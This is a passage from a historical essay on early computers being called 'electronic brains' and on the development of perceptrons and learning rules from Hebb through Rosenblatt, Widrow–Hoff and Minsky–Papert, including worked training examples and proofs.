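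The mathematician Arthur Burks told the reporters that he was about to add 5,000 numbers together, and pushed a button. ENIAC finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have been in the air for 30 seconds. A person with a desk calculator needed three days to do the same calculation.

Martin studied how the press covered this, using 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. All came from one archive, the court papers of a later lawsuit between the computer companies Sperry Rand and Honeywell, which included the files of John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors. She looked mainly at headlines and noted the nouns, adjectives and verbs they used to describe the machine. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer. The headlines portrayed the machine as fast,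 intelligent, infallible and conscious.

Some headlines were extravagant, such as "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein" in the *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* and "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology" in the *New York World-Telegram*. Others were sober, such as "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" in the *New York Times*. Martin prints 26 headlines from 15 February, the first day of coverage, and ten contain the word "brain". One of the ten calls ENIAC the "Brain Child" of a man from Johns Hopkins University, an ordinary expression for an invention. Three more put "brain" or "robot brain" in quotation marks, so their editors presumably knew it was a figure of speech.

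These are only the examples Martin chose to print. She gives no totals for each metaphor, so we can't tell from her study how common the brain comparison was. She also assumed without checking that the archive's clippings were typical of the whole press. Her reliance on headlines, which she defends with earlier research on how they shape opinion, is a bigger problem, because the articles themselves were often more careful. Below the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", the *New York Journal-American* reported the War Department's warning that the machine did not replace creative human thinking. The *Baltimore Sun* quoted Mauchly making the same point. That October a school pupil wrote to ask him about doing algebra by computer, and he answered that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", so someone first had to work out which arithmetic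 it should do.

### Britain, autumn 1946

Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematician who had visited Philadelphia to test ENIAC, described the machine in *Nature* on 12 October 1946 under the title *The ENIAC, an Electronic Computing Machine*. On 1 November *The Times* of London ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain: Solving Abstruse Problems; Valves with a Memory" (valves are vacuum tubes). Hartree wrote to complain. His letter, printed under a heading that described "electronic brain" as a misleading term and included the words "No Substitute for Thought", appeared in *The Times* the following week.

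Admiral Lord Mountbatten, who had commanded the Allied forces in South-East Asia, was more enthusiastic. *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), a short report in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*, says he predicted that such a machine could play chess and that the reference library of the future would be a memory machine the size of a large desk. He said the world faced "a revolution of the mind", and he scolded scientists who stayed in their ivory towers and took no responsibility for the results of their discoveries.

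Martin blames the newspapers for ignoring Hartree, but some of the language came from official sources. On 6 November the British government's research department announced the National Physical Laboratory's Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, in a press release that called it "a New Automatic Brain". Three days later Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, introduced it on BBC radio. He told listeners that "a young Cambridge Mathematician by name Turing" had worked out how far a machine could imitate the processes of thought, and was now showing the laboratory how to build one. He hoped the ACE would "correspond to a rather higher level of the brain" than the American machines. As an example, he said the ACE could do one thing if a result was greater than 7 and another if it wasn't.

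Hartree gave his own BBC talk on 11 December. He thought it fair to credit a machine that could choose in this way with "a limited amount of judgement", but he rejected "electronic brain" because a person had to decide in advance what the machine should do in every case. Physics Today's *Douglas Hartree* quotes him as saying that the ACE's implications were "so vast that we cannot conceive how they will affect our civilisation". He compared the ACE's speed to travelling from London to Cambridge in five seconds.

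Some people who repeated Hartree's correction still found it hard to avoid comparing computers to brains. In July 1949 a columnist in The Spectator (1949) told readers that Cambridge's new computer, the EDSAC, worked 15,000 times faster than the smartest brain. He then reminded them that it was "not a mechanical brain", before saying that it had a memory.

### Following orders

Hartree's argument was about a century old. Ada Lovelace had written of Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine that it could do only what people knew how to order it to perform, and Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, follows the dispute over this idea between Hartree and Turing from 1946 to 1951. (The newspapers didn't always keep the two sides straight. Martin cites an article from November 1946 in which Turing warns that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". It would be an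 odd thing for him to say, and Gonçalves contrasts the phrase with the call to give machines "fair play", which was Turing's.)

The BBC broadcast five talks on automatic calculating machines in May and June 1951. Hartree conceded in his talk that a program could modify its own instructions while it ran, but said that the programmer had to think out these modifications too, and that the machine carried everything out "literally and blindly and without thinking".

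Turing, who spoke on 15 May, agreed that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but he denied that they must know the consequences of their orders. For example, it is easy to write instructions for finding the ten-thousandth prime number without knowing which number will come out. So a programmer can provide for every case without having foreseen every result. This is a good answer to the claim that a computer can never surprise its programmer, but it doesn't show that the computer thinks, since a roulette wheel also gives results that nobody foresaw.

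His other, more ambitious argument was that if real brains are "a sort of machine", a digital computer with a suitable program will behave like a brain. He relied on his 1936 work, which had shown that a single universal machine, given the right instructions and enough storage, can imitate any other machine in a very large class. A digital computer is a practical version of the universal machine, so if the brain belongs to that class, some program will imitate it. This is a problem for Hartree's objection, because blindly following instructions can't rule out thought if a brain's own activity could be set out as instructions.

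The weak point in Turing's argument is the assumption that the brain belongs to the class. Turing believed that brains obey physical laws, but that does not make it obvious that a step-by-step procedure could reproduce everything they do. Jones cites Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who finds that Turing became more aware of this gap in his later writings. Even if the brain belongs to the class, the argument has the same limits as Sutskever's "digital brain" argument of 2025. Turing was clear that the programs of 1951 did not make computers into brains. He also acknowledged that most scientists probably considered the phrase "mechanical brain" a "newspaper stunt", though he quoted a mathematician who had told him privately that computers were brains ("you and I know that they are").

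Other speakers argued from what computers are made of. In June 1950, the physicist Donald MacKay explained to listeners how a computer stores numbers in binary, apparently to show how unlike a mind it was. Jones objects that nobody knew whether a similar account of the brain's smallest parts would make thought look any more likely. The zoologist John Zachary Young, who studied octopuses, argued in the BBC's Reith lectures later that year that dividing a body into ever smaller parts doesn't lead to full knowledge of it, because what matters is how the parts are organized. He was still willing to compare brains with machines. An octopus has to steer towards a crab and away from a shark, and he thought the latest calculating machines offered hints about how it decides.

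MacKay thought a different kind of machine might imitate people more convincingly. He imagined gates that open only when a signal exceeds a randomly varying threshold, so that the machine's reactions would be probabilistic instead of fixed. This design is much closer to a network of artificial neurons than anything in the computers that newspapers were calling brains.

### A brain with two light bulbs

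Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949) gave the comparison its fullest popular statement. Berkeley was a former insurance executive and the most active member of the new Association for Computing Machinery, so he knew how the machines worked. According to *This Day In Information* (2010), he likened them to a brain "made of hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves". He told the history of ENIAC as the life of a child prodigy. In the extracts on the web page *Giant Brains*, its father is the Army's Ordnance Department, and in February 1946 "he" starts to earn his own living "by electronic thinking".

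By Berkeley's definition, a mechanical brain only had to handle information, move it from one part to another and control the order of its own operations flexibly. His book included instructions for building one at home, called Simon, which had relays, two paper-tape readers and two light bulbs.

By this definition, thinking machines already existed, but anything that follows from being a "brain" in this sense must also be true of Simon. Berkeley predicted that computers would quickly match the human brain and eventually outdo it, and he expected them to translate languages, recognize speech and give psychological therapy. *We Have Never Been Digital*, in Communications of the ACM, also lists automatic lawnmowers and cooking machines among his predictions. Many of these forecasts were good, although he was far too optimistic about the timing. They depended on how much faster and cheaper the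 machines would become and on what programmers would learn to do with them, and none of them followed from the definition.

Herbert Simon, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence, first learned about computers from Berkeley's book and built a small logic kit sold by mail order as a "genuine brain machine". When he and his colleagues began work on artificial intelligence in the mid-1950s, they used a stricter standard than Berkeley's, counting a computer as thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it worked out a payroll. *Conjoined Twins* calls this a retreat from the idea that every digital computer was already thinking.

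### Jobs and the campaign against the term

Berkeley also asked what he would do when a robot made all his skills worthless. Wiener raised the same problem on the BBC in April 1951. He expected the price of a controlling machine to fall to perhaps hundreds of pounds, about the cost of a single labourer. He warned that a few people might make quick fortunes from factories while the factories' former workers had no jobs.

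Office workers had reason to fear that the "electronic brain" would replace them. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss shouts at an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. In the film *Desk Set* (1957), a computer brought in to help a television network's research department fires the whole department and the head of the network. Before buying a computer, a company usually sent in efficiency experts to ask people exactly what they did all day, so management's promises that nobody would lose their job weren't very convincing.

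A 1961 study by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics covered 20 companies where a large new computer had affected 2,800 employees, and found that only nine of those employees had lost their jobs. Yood points out that the figure is a little misleading, because a company could reduce its office staff considerably without laying anyone off. Some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

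The business-machine industry responded to these fears with a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to counter the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs. The industry was partly to blame for the fears, since consultants had been assuring executives that computers would rival and surpass people at many business tasks. In practice, the early machines mostly did simple work such as payroll. Yood suggests that the "giant brain" image was perhaps the biggest reason why computers were slow to reach their potential in business, but he also gives more ordinary reasons. The technology was immature, business decisions were hard to turn into programs, and senior executives didn't want to hand their data over to young computer managers. The cartoons are good evidence of public anxiety, but they are much weaker evidence that this anxiety slowed the adoption of computers.

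Hollywood kept using the image regardless. *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N* describes *The Honeymoon Machine* (1961), in which a scientist shows three senators a naval computer and talks about its "cortex", "grey matter" and "electronic nerves". When they ask whether it can think, he gives a qualified no.

Scientists supplied some of this language themselves. *Imagining the thinking machine* criticizes Martin for contrasting journalists who exaggerated with researchers who were accurate. It draws on about 200 articles published from 1950 to 1975 in *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, where researchers often wrote for a wider public. In a 1950 article, Walter suggested that the engineers who designed the great computers had been "copying their own brains" without realizing it. The articles are too late to show who started the comparison in 1946, but together with Darwin's talk and the government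 press release, they make it hard to blame headline writers alone.

### What Americans told Robert Lee

In 1963 Robert Lee surveyed the American public about computers. The trade magazine *Datamation* published an article by him in December 1966, based on 3,000 personal interviews, and summed up the result as public unease over the computer's "purported ability to think". Lee published a fuller analysis in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. He had asked people whether they agreed with various statements about computers, and their answers grouped into two separate attitudes. One was that computers are tools that benefit people, and the other was that they are awesome thinking machines. A person could hold both attitudes or neither.

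Martin lists five of the statements that belong to the second attitude:

- Computers can think like a human being thinks.
- They sort of make you feel that machines can be smarter than people.
- There is no limit to what they can do.
- Electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening.
- They are so amazing that they stagger your imagination.

Only the first of these directly asserts that computers think. Someone who knew that ENIAC only did arithmetic could still find 5,000 additions a second staggering. The fourth statement uses the term "electronic brain", so responses to it can't show whether people would have chosen the term on their own. Martin writes that "a significant number" of people still held this view in Lee's survey and in three others up to 1991, but she gives no percentages.

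She points out that the press had been presenting exactly these images for nearly 20 years, and concludes that the press shaped the public's attitudes. The attitudes do match the images, but Lee's survey can't show that headlines caused either attitude. He questioned people once, 17 years after the ENIAC announcement, and by then they could have picked up the idea of a thinking machine from Berkeley, a film, a salesman or the computer at their own office. To separate these influences, he would have needed to know what each person had read and seen, or what people had believed before 1946. The useful-tool attitude could have come from the newspapers just as easily, since the same reports that called ENIAC a brain also promised better weather forecasts and faster engineering.

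## Hebb, Rosenblatt and networks that learn, 1949 to 1962

Someone had to design every connection in the nets of 1943, and none of the connections could change afterwards. If all the neurons stopped firing, even for a moment, the nets would also lose whatever was stored in their loops. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, objected in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) that one wrong connection could stop some of these designs from working at all, and that anatomists saw no sign of such precise wiring in the brain.

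### Hebb's rule and Lashley's rats

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb suggested how experience might change the connections. If one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, he proposed, some growth or chemical change makes the first neuron better at firing the second. Hebb put this in words, but later writers usually give it as a formula:

Δw = η · x · y

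Here x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, η is a small positive number and Δw is the change in the weight between the two neurons. If η is 0.1 and both neurons fire (x = y = 1), a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.6. If either neuron is silent, the weight stays at 0.5.

Hebb's rule is attractive as biology because it depends only on what is present at the synapse. But it strengthens a connection whether or not the result helped the animal, and in this simple form the weights can only grow. Hebb expected neurons that are often active together to form "cell assemblies", each corresponding to an elementary idea or perception. Rosenblatt, who drew heavily on Hebb, thought this account was too loosely defined to test, and regarded it as a description of what a good model might eventually look like.

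Rosenblatt's other starting point was a set of experiments by the American psychologist Karl Lashley, who trained rats on tasks such as mazes and then removed parts of the cortex. The rats did worse roughly in proportion to how much cortex Lashley had removed, and he couldn't find a place where removing tissue erased a particular memory. He concluded that memories are spread widely and that most parts of the cortex can stand in for one another. Rosenblatt began his project to find a mechanism that would explain this.

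By 1962 he thought Lashley had gone too far. Damage to the visual cortex causes permanent blindness in the matching part of the visual field, so other areas can't take over every function. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had also evoked long, vivid sequences of past experience by stimulating single points on patients' brains, which is hard to reconcile with a memory that is spread evenly.

### The first learning machines

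In 1951 Marvin Minsky, then a graduate student, and Dean Edmonds built a learning machine of about 40 units out of vacuum tubes and motors. It simulated a rat learning its way through a maze, and it kept working when some of its parts were faulty.

Others used digital computers to simulate networks. Rosenblatt credited Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark with the first successful simulation of learning in a randomly connected network, in 1954. He said their method of extending a learned response to similar patterns was essentially the one he later found in simple perceptrons. At IBM, Nathaniel Rochester's group tried to test Hebb's cell assemblies and had to invent many of the details that Hebb had left out. The results were inconclusive, and Rosenblatt didn't treat them as evidence against Hebb, because it was unclear whether the group had tested Hebb's theory or their own.

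### Three kinds of unit

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) assumed that the important networks in a newborn brain are largely random, with only a few genetic constraints, and differ from one animal to the next. He also guessed that the brain may never store images of what it has seen. On this view, which he called "connectionist", experience leaves behind only a tendency to respond in a particular way, stored in the changed connections.

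He used "perceptron" for a whole family of networks. The simplest, which the 1962 book calls an elementary perceptron, has three kinds of unit:

- **Sensory units** form a "retina". Each one puts out 1 if enough light falls on it and 0 if not.
- **Association units** each receive connections from a few sensory units, usually chosen at random. Some of these connections excite (+1) and others inhibit (−1). The unit puts out 1 if its total reaches a threshold. These connections never change.
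- **The response unit** adds up the weights of all the association units that are active. It puts out +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. These weights are the only thing in the network that learns.

To see why the middle layer matters, take a retina of just four points in a square. The task is to answer +1 if a row is lit (top or bottom) and −1 if a column is lit (left or right). If the four points connected directly to the response unit, no set of weights would work. The two rows together cover every point once, and so do the two columns. The totals for the rows therefore add up to the same number as the totals for the columns, and that number can't be both positive and negative. (Rosenblatt left it to his readers to satisfy themselves that a network without association units can't manage every classification.)

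Now add four association units, A to D, each with a threshold of one and two excitatory connections. Suppose the random wiring connects A to the two top points, B to the two bottom points, C to the two left points and D to the two right points. Lighting the top row activates A, C and D, because each is connected to at least one lit point. The bottom row activates B, C and D; the left column activates A, B and C; and the right column activates A, B and D.

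### Learning from mistakes

The perceptrons of the 1958 paper learned by several rules, most of which simply strengthened active units. The rule that became famous is the error-correction procedure in the 1962 book. If the response is right, the trainer changes nothing. If it is wrong, or if the weights of the active association units sum to zero, the trainer adds 1 to each of those weights when the answer should have been +1 and subtracts 1 when it should have been −1.

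All the weights in the example start at zero:

| Step | Lit | Active units | Total | Wanted | Change | Weights of A, B, C, D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top row | A, C, D | 0 | + | add 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | bottom row | B, C, D | 2 | + | none | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 3 | left column | A, B, C | 2 | − | subtract 1 | 0, −1, 0, 1 |
| 4 | right column | A, B, D | 0 | − | subtract 1 | −1, −2, 0, 0 |
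| 5 | top row | A, C, D | −1 | + | add 1 | 0, −2, 1, 1 |
| 6 | bottom row | B, C, D | 0 | + | add 1 | 0, −1, 2, 2 |
| 7 | left column | A, B, C | 1 | − | subtract 1 | −1, −2, 1, 2 |
| 8 | right column | A, B, D | −1 | − | none | −1, −2, 1, 2 |
| 9 | top row | A, C, D | 2 | + | none | −1, −2, 1, 2 |
| 10 | bottom row | B, C, D | 1 | + | none | −1, −2, 1, 2 |
| 11 | left column | A, B, C | −2 | − | none | −1, −2, 1, 2 |
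| 12 | right column | A, B, D | −1 | − | none | −1, −2, 1, 2 |

The corrections for the columns at steps 3 and 4 made the answers for both rows wrong, including one that had been right, and the second pass fixed them. After six corrections the network makes no more mistakes. A and B, which each respond to both columns but only one row, have ended up with negative weights.

This differs from Hebb's rule, in which the change to a synapse depends on the two neurons it joins. Here the change depends on the sending unit and on somebody outside the network who knows the right answer. Rosenblatt thought a brain might do something similar by releasing a chemical that affects whichever connections have just been active. But he saw that this would be difficult in a network with many response units, because the chemical would have to reach only the connections to the units that were wrong.

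### When training is bound to succeed

Rosenblatt's central theorem concerns an elementary perceptron learning to give the correct answer for each pattern in a set. If some set of weights gets every answer right, the error-correction procedure is guaranteed to find such a set after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of patterns, as long as each pattern keeps recurring.

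His first proof wasn't rigorous, and several colleagues helped repair it. Novikoff gave a short proof with a geometric interpretation in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons* (1963). The version now usual in textbooks tracks two quantities as the corrections accumulate. Let w be the current weights, starting from zero, and w* some set of weights that solves the task. Let m be the smallest distance from zero of any total that w* produces, and n the largest number of association units that any pattern activates.

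1. Multiply each weight in w by the matching weight in w* and add up the products. Every correction raises this sum, w·w*, by at least m, so after k corrections it is at least km.
2. Add up the squares of the current weights to get |w|². Every correction raises this by at most n, because the trainer steps in only when the total is zero or has the wrong sign. After k corrections it is at most kn.

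Since w·w* can never be larger than |w| times |w*|, it follows that km ≤ √(kn) · |w*|, and therefore

k ≤ n|w*|² / m²

In the example, the weights −1, −1, 1, 1 also solve the task, with totals of 1 for the rows and −1 for the columns. With n = 3, |w*|² = 4 and m = 1, the limit is 12 corrections, and the network needed six.

The requirement that a solution exist rules out many classifications. Rosenblatt proved that if there are more patterns than association units, the network can't learn every way of sorting them. For a random sorting into two classes, the chance that a solution exists falls towards zero as the number of patterns grows. He also showed that a perceptron with one association unit for every possible pattern could learn any classification, but he called this construction "clearly uneconomical". A retina of 20 by 20 points would require 2⁴⁰⁰ units, far more than there are atoms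 in the observable universe.

When a solution exists, a perceptron can learn it quickly. Rosenblatt simulated ten perceptrons that had to tell horizontal from vertical bars on a 20-by-20 retina, using 40 different bars. With the error-correction rule, all ten reached perfect performance within 300 training examples. When he made the direction of each correction random, only two of the ten did so within 2,000.

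The theorem also covers only the patterns used in training. An elementary perceptron classifies a new pattern by how much it overlaps with the old ones. If it has learned to tell squares from triangles on one side of the retina, it does no better than chance when they appear on the other side, where they don't overlap with any of the training patterns. Rosenblatt hoped that extra layers, or connections between association units, would solve this, but he listed how to train the earlier connections efficiently among the problems still open.

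### The Mark I

The laboratory also built a perceptron, the Mark I, with money from the US Navy. A camera projected an image onto a 20-by-20 grid of photocells. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes the wiring from the photocells to the association units as "effectively random". The machine had 512 association units and eight response units.

Each adjustable weight was a variable resistor turned by a small electric motor. To erase what the machine had learned, the operator turned a switch, waited about ten minutes until the motors became inaudible, and then repeated the process at the next setting. Rosenblatt considered the motors and the huge wiring panel "intolerable solutions for very large systems" and expected better electronics to replace them. He thought a simulation or mathematics would answer most questions as well as a physical machine.

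In one experiment, John Hay taught the Mark I to tell the letter E from the letter X while deliberately giving it the wrong answer 30 percent of the time. It still learned to get every letter right. The wrong answers pushed the weights in the wrong direction, but the right answers had a larger combined effect.

It did less well when it had to pick out one shape from many. Murray (1961), in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, reported these results:

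| What the machine had to find | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The letter X, tested against nine other letters | 10 of 10 | 53 of 90 |
| A ship against a cluttered background | 20 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| An aircraft inside a revetment (a protective bank) | 11 of 12 | 2 of 36 |

In the first test, the machine mistook every E and every O for an X, but only one K in ten. With a simpler set of shapes, combining the responses to four positions of the same image cut false alarms from 27 percent to 3 percent. For the ships and aircraft, Murray used silhouettes made from tracings of photographs, because the retina couldn't register shades of grey and its resolution turned an ordinary aerial photograph into a jumble of black spots. A person had therefore already separated each object from its surroundings.

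Murray described the Mark I as a minimal model of part of the brain's visual system and said the laboratory would use purpose-built machines for its future work on photographs. The group was already separating its scientific work from its engineering.

### Why probability, and why a brain

In his 1958 paper, Rosenblatt wrote that symbolic logic was the wrong language for describing the brain. It suits a network whose every connection is known, but neuroscientists know only roughly how many connections a cell has, how far they reach, and what proportion of them are inhibitory. He used probability theory instead, which can describe how networks with these general properties behave on average. For example, he calculated the chance that an association unit that responds to one pattern will also respond to another, and used it to predict how fast the network would learn.

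In 1962 Rosenblatt expanded the argument into a criticism of everyone who followed McCulloch and Pitts in starting with a task and designing a net to perform it. He argued that psychologists couldn't define the tasks precisely enough, and that the designs often needed more neurons than the animal had. Many different nets could perform the same task, so finding one revealed little about the brain, and nobody could trace real connections finely enough to check whether the brain used it. The theorist also couldn't learn much from analysing the finished net, because it did what its designer had put into it.

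The psychologist Stuart Sutherland had argued against Hebb that if every brain has different circuits, nobody will ever explain behaviour in detail from those circuits. The objection applied to Rosenblatt as well, who replied that physicists derive reliable laws about gases from the random motion of molecules. This is a reasonable answer for properties that depend on averages, but some wiring isn't random, as the regrowth of the frog's optic nerve shows. Rosenblatt accepted that real brains mix precise and random connections in unknown proportions.

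Rosenblatt's best evidence for the random approach was that it reproduced Lashley's result. In a large perceptron, each association unit contributes to many responses and each response draws on many units, so removing some units makes all the responses slightly worse without erasing any particular one. In the four-unit example, by contrast, losing D would spoil the answers for both rows. But Rosenblatt had chosen the design with Lashley's findings in mind, and any system that spreads its memory over many parts would behave in much the same way. The match therefore showed that his theory was possible, but did not make it much more likely than its rivals.

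Rosenblatt nevertheless insisted that a perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He wanted to know which physical conditions are enough for perception and memory to appear, and inventors were welcome to use the results. He was partly defending himself, since newspapers had greeted the perceptron as a thinking robot and engineers were judging it as a gadget. But the claim also fits how he worked. He spent much of his book on what each type of network couldn't do, because he used those failures to find where the model differed from a brain.

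In his 1958 paper, Rosenblatt had already compared the perceptron to brain-damaged patients whom the neurologist Kurt Goldstein had described as coping with concrete things but not with abstract relations. A perceptron could learn to name a shape's colour if the shape was on the left and its form if the shape was on the right, but it did poorly with "name the object left of the square". Rosenblatt thought that a more advanced principle was needed.

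### What he knew he had left out

Rosenblatt was open about the simplifications:

- A single real neuron may do work that takes a whole network of simple units.
- In most of his analyses a weight could change from positive to negative. He called this "clearly a non-biological artifact" and showed that pairs of excitatory and inhibitory units could do the same job.
- The weights in his basic model could grow without limit, which he considered implausible in any physical system.
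- The trainer, who knows the right answers and adjusts exactly the right connections, was "a sort of deus ex machina".
- Nobody knew how synapses store memories. He had suggested a chemical mechanism himself, but called the whole subject speculative.

The last two matter most because they concern learning, which the perceptron was supposed to explain. A physiologist who accepted simple units as stand-ins for complicated neurons could still ask what in the brain does the trainer's job. Rosenblatt suggested that the network might make small random changes to its weights and keep those followed by less "discomfort". Early simulations looked promising, but he had no evidence that animals do this.

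He also set brain models the demanding test of correctly predicting something about living creatures that nobody had yet observed. In a 1958 paper he had claimed that his theory could predict learning from six measurable quantities, such as the number of connections per cell and the threshold. But the learning curves in that paper came from his equations, and he didn't compare them with any animal's. Four years later he admitted that his group had done little to gather physiological data. The perceptron had shown that a randomly wired network can learn to classify patterns, which was new and important, but it left open whether brains learn that way.

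### ADALINE

At Stanford in 1960, the electrical engineer Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff described a very similar device, ADALINE, which also gave one of two answers depending on the sign of a weighted sum. The name originally stood for "adaptive linear neuron", but Widrow and Hoff presented it as a self-adapting circuit and didn't need it to explain anything about brains.

The main difference was in how it learned. The perceptron rule looks only at whether the final answer is right. Widrow and Hoff compared the total itself, s, with a target t, usually +1 or −1, and tried to make the squared error (t − s)² as small as possible. The resulting rule is the one that moved the three-input unit's output from 0.3 towards 0.5 in the opening example. Each weight changes by a small fraction η of the error, times its input x:

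Δw = η(t − s)x

In the example above, the top row gives the finished perceptron a total of 2. The perceptron rule does not change the weights, because 2 is positive. With a target of 1 and η = 0.1, the Widrow–Hoff rule lowers the weights of A, C and D by 0.1 each, which reduces the total to 1.7.

If no perfect solution exists, the perceptron rule keeps changing the weights for ever, while the Widrow–Hoff rule, with small enough steps, settles close to the weights with the lowest average squared error. But those weights can misclassify a pattern even when a perfect solution exists, because the rule also adjusts the weights to reduce errors in totals that already have the right sign. Engineers often care more about a small average error than a perfect score, and real-world signals are rarely free of noise. They later used the Widrow–Hoff rule to cancel echoes on telephone lines and correct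 distortion in modems. In later years, Widrow's device was more often called an "adaptive linear element".

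## The perceptron's publicity and the quarrel over its limits, 1958 to 1973

The public heard about the perceptron before anyone had built one. The Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's work, presented the perceptron to the press in Washington on 7 July 1958, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*. That entry's title is wrong, since Minsky and Edmonds had built a network seven years earlier. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reconstructs the event from press reports and interviews. Rosenblatt took part alongside Marshall Yovits, who managed his Navy funding.

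The Weather Bureau's IBM 704, a two-million-dollar digital computer, ran a simulation of a perceptron. In one experiment, the simulated perceptron received 100 squares, each placed at random on the left or right of a field, and identified the correct side 97 times. The *New York Times* reported Rosenblatt as saying that it had learned to tell left from right after thirty or forty squares, almost as a child would.

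This was about the easiest task he could have chosen for a machine that classifies by overlap, since squares on the left overlap with each other much more than with squares on the right. A single unit wired straight to the retina, without association units, can do it with a weight of +1 for every point on the left and −1 for every point on the right. Olazaran points out that the same machine couldn't have distinguished triangles from squares of about the same size if they had appeared at random on both sides.

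### Who promised what

The first *Times* report said the Navy expected its new machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* attributes a very similar prediction to Rosenblatt himself, in which the brains would reproduce on an assembly line. He may have made the remark and the reporter may have presented it as the Navy's expectation, but these accounts aren't enough to establish that.

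Other predictions are easier to trace. The *Times* ran a second report on 13 July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* reproduces. Rosenblatt said in the report that later perceptrons would recognize people and call out their names, and that print, handwriting and spoken commands were within reach. Translating speech into another language would take one more step, which he called difficult. *The New Yorker* called the perceptron "the first serious rival to the human brain ever devised" and credited it with something like original thought. Rosenblatt himself wrote much the same in 1959, when he called it a machine "capable of having original ideas".

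The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), which went to government agencies and contractors, said that the pilot machine was about a year from completion and didn't mention walking or consciousness. But it also announced a proven concept for the first artificial system that could perceive and identify the things around it "without any human training or control". It claimed that the perceptron didn't conflict with anything known about the nervous system, and that it organized its surroundings in a way related to the human idea of similarity. By 1962, however, Rosenblatt had conceded that simple perceptrons group patterns only by how much they overlap. The newsletter accepted outside contributions, so Rosenblatt's own laboratory may have drafted the entry.

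Yovits told Olazaran that the Navy's research office and the Cornell laboratory had both welcomed the publicity because a government agency has to show the public what it is doing in order to keep its support.

In the preface to his 1962 book, Rosenblatt gave three reasons why many scientists had reacted badly. His early reports had lacked mathematical rigour. The popular press had fallen on the 1958 announcement like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", with headlines such as "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", from a newspaper in Oklahoma. The third reason, which he thought was perhaps the most important, was that critics mistook a programme for explaining brains for an attempt to engineer intelligent machines. (He was also tired of people who treated "Perceptron" as the name of one particular gadget. When they asked how Perceptron was performing, he was tempted to ask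 after Neutron and Electron.)

His complaint about the press is fair about the Frankenstein headline, but he didn't mention that readers who expected a machine to greet them by name had got the idea from him.

### The quarrel with Minsky

Minsky and Rosenblatt had attended the Bronx High School of Science together. By the late 1950s Minsky had moved from learning networks to symbolic AI, and many people remembered the two men's heated arguments at conferences as "great spectator sport", in the words of the historian Pamela McCorduck. One scientist told her that Rosenblatt was "a press agent's dream". Charles Rosen, who worked on a neural network machine called Minos at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), suspected that Minsky was jealous of an upstart who had become famous in a field Minsky had abandoned. Rosen was not neutral, since Minsky had attacked his project too.

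Minsky also had technical objections. At first he hadn't believed Rosenblatt's claim that a perceptron would always learn a task if a solution existed. The claim turned out to be correct, but Minsky "started to worry about what such a machine could not do". In 1961 he wrote that randomly wired nets could probably never recognize, for example, figures with two separate parts. Seymour Papert, a South African mathematician who had studied learning with the psychologist Jean Piaget in Geneva, joined him at MIT in 1963. They spent several years trying to prove such hunches and published the book *Perceptrons* in 1969.

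Minsky and Papert thought that comparing the perceptron to the brain had helped to mislead people. They attributed the perceptron's popularity partly to an image of the brain as "a rather loosely organized, randomly interconnected network of relatively simple devices".

### Exclusive-or

The limitation that people most often associate with the book was already well known. Exclusive-or is the task of answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit has inputs x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than its threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

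| x₁, x₂ | Should the unit fire? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1, 0 | yes | w₁ > θ |
| 0, 1 | yes | w₂ > θ |
| 1, 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition θ isn't negative, so 2θ ≥ θ and w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four conditions.

One extra unit solves the problem. It fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives the two inputs directly, each with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. If only one input is on, the total is 1 and the output unit fires. If both are on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not fire.

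J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to explain the limits of single-layer networks in a review published in 1961, eight years before *Perceptrons*. He also identified the harder problem, that nobody had a general rule for training the intermediate units.

### Parity and connectedness

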